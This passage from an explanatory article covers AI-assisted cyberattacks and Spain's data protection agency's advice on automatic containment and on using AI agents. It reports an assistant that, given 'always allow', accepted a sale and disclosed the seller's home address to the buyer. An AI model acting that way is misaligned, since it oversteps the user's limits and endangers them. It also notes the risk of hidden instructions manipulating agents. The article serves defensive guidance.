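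Even there, AI can give attackers flaws that they didn't have before. In May, Google identified a criminal who was exploiting a zero-day with code that AI had helped to develop, El Español reported. Spain's central bank discussed Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which had found flaws that had gone undetected for decades (Banco de España, 2026). In the bank's view, the model was new in that it could find flaws automatically and combine them, sharply reducing the time between discovery and possible misuse. Exploiting a flaw is an old technique, but AI could expose organisations to attacks on software that had seemed safe for 20 years.

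#### Why speed alone matters

If AI only makes old techniques faster, the old advice on measures that don't depend on anyone reacting should still be enough. Multi-factor authentication and data minimisation, for example, are about as useful against a fast intruder as a slow one.

Containment is different because it works only if detection and response together take less time than the intruder needs to do harm. An organisation that detects an intruder in five minutes and takes another 40 to suspend the account would stop someone who needs three hours, but not an agent that needs 20 minutes. If software could suspend the account within a minute of detection, the organisation would stop both.

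Known attacks with agents have often taken hours rather than minutes, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. El Español also reported Google's account of an attacker whose agents planned, created and ran a mass credential theft in under six hours. An alert employee could intervene in that time, but many organisations have nobody watching at night, so a similar attack that began at midnight would be over before staff arrived at eight.

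The scale of attacks that AI makes possible matters most to small organisations. Josep Albors of the security company ESET told Telecinco in September that AI lets criminals attack more targets at once, including companies they could not attack before. Businesses that were too small to interest skilled hackers may therefore need protections they could previously do without.

Defences that depend on recognising a fixed pattern are weaker against agents that can adapt. The agents in Google's case dealt with errors as they arose and could switch network addresses, so blocking a single address would have been of limited use.

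The AEPD's advice therefore differs from ordinary good practice mainly on response times and automatic containment, while the rest is mostly familiar but more urgent. Huergo (2026), in *Richard Horne, experto en ciberseguridad*, reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that organisations had "months, not years" to protect their systems from AI. Candau was more optimistic about the longer term, telling Telecinco that security would be much better in four or five years because AI would help produce safer software.

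### Can automatic responses do harm?

The main objection to automatic containment is that it can block the wrong people. Real intrusions are rare compared with ordinary logins, so even an accurate system may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation has 20,000 logins a day and its software wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. That is 20 wrong blocks a day, or 7,300 a year. If the organisation has one real intrusion that year and the software catches it, only one block in 7,301 is correct.

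An online shop might accept that if each mistake delays a customer by two minutes, but a hospital might not, because a doctor who can't open a patient's record in an emergency could make a dangerous decision. Losing access to personal data can also be an availability breach, so a badly designed defence could itself cause a data breach.

An AI system that chooses the response may also misinterpret its input, or an intruder may manipulate the system. Stackscale warned that "speed without governance can create new risks", but also that defenders fall behind if governance is slow.

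A sensible compromise is to automate actions that are quick to reverse and leave the others to a person. If an account starts probing an application for flaws, software might suspend its editing rights for 15 minutes. A person should decide whether to shut down the whole application or restore a database, because a mistake could lose days of work. The CCN's method for evaluating AI products similarly requires human supervision before critical or irreversible actions, according to HeadTopics' *CCN publica guía de 27 requisitos de ciberseguridad*.

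This compromise would have suited the Spanish case if the agent's search of the application was noticeable. Suspending the account could have prevented the alterations, and a false alarm would have delayed a legitimate user by a few minutes. But if the agent needed only a few ordinary-looking requests, the software might not have reacted.

### The AEPD's advice on using agents

Unlike the September post, two other sets of advice from the AEPD are for organisations and people who use agents themselves.

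The AEPD published its guidance on agentic AI for organisations on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The agency considered it harmful to either reject the technology irrationally or accept it uncritically. It suggested precautions such as hard limits on the number of steps an agent can take, actions that people can reverse, and a second person's approval for some decisions.

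The ten-point list of 27 October is for members of the public who use AI assistants. OKdiario recounted the agency's example of someone who asked an assistant to sell an item and pressed "always allow", expecting it to check before accepting an offer. The assistant agreed to a sale and gave the seller's home address to the buyer, who turned up there.

The AEPD advises users never to type passwords or card numbers into a chat and to require confirmation before an agent sends a message or makes a payment. It warns that no measure eliminates the risk of hidden instructions. It therefore discourages tasks such as "answer all my new emails", which combine strangers' messages, private information and the power to act for the user. The agency also wants providers to offer a history of what an agent has done and an immediate way to stop it.

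This advice could also protect an organisation from outside attackers, because an intruder can take over or manipulate an agent with broad permissions. The AEPD has not said whether the organisation in the September case used agents of its own, and nothing in the published account suggests that the attacker exploited one.
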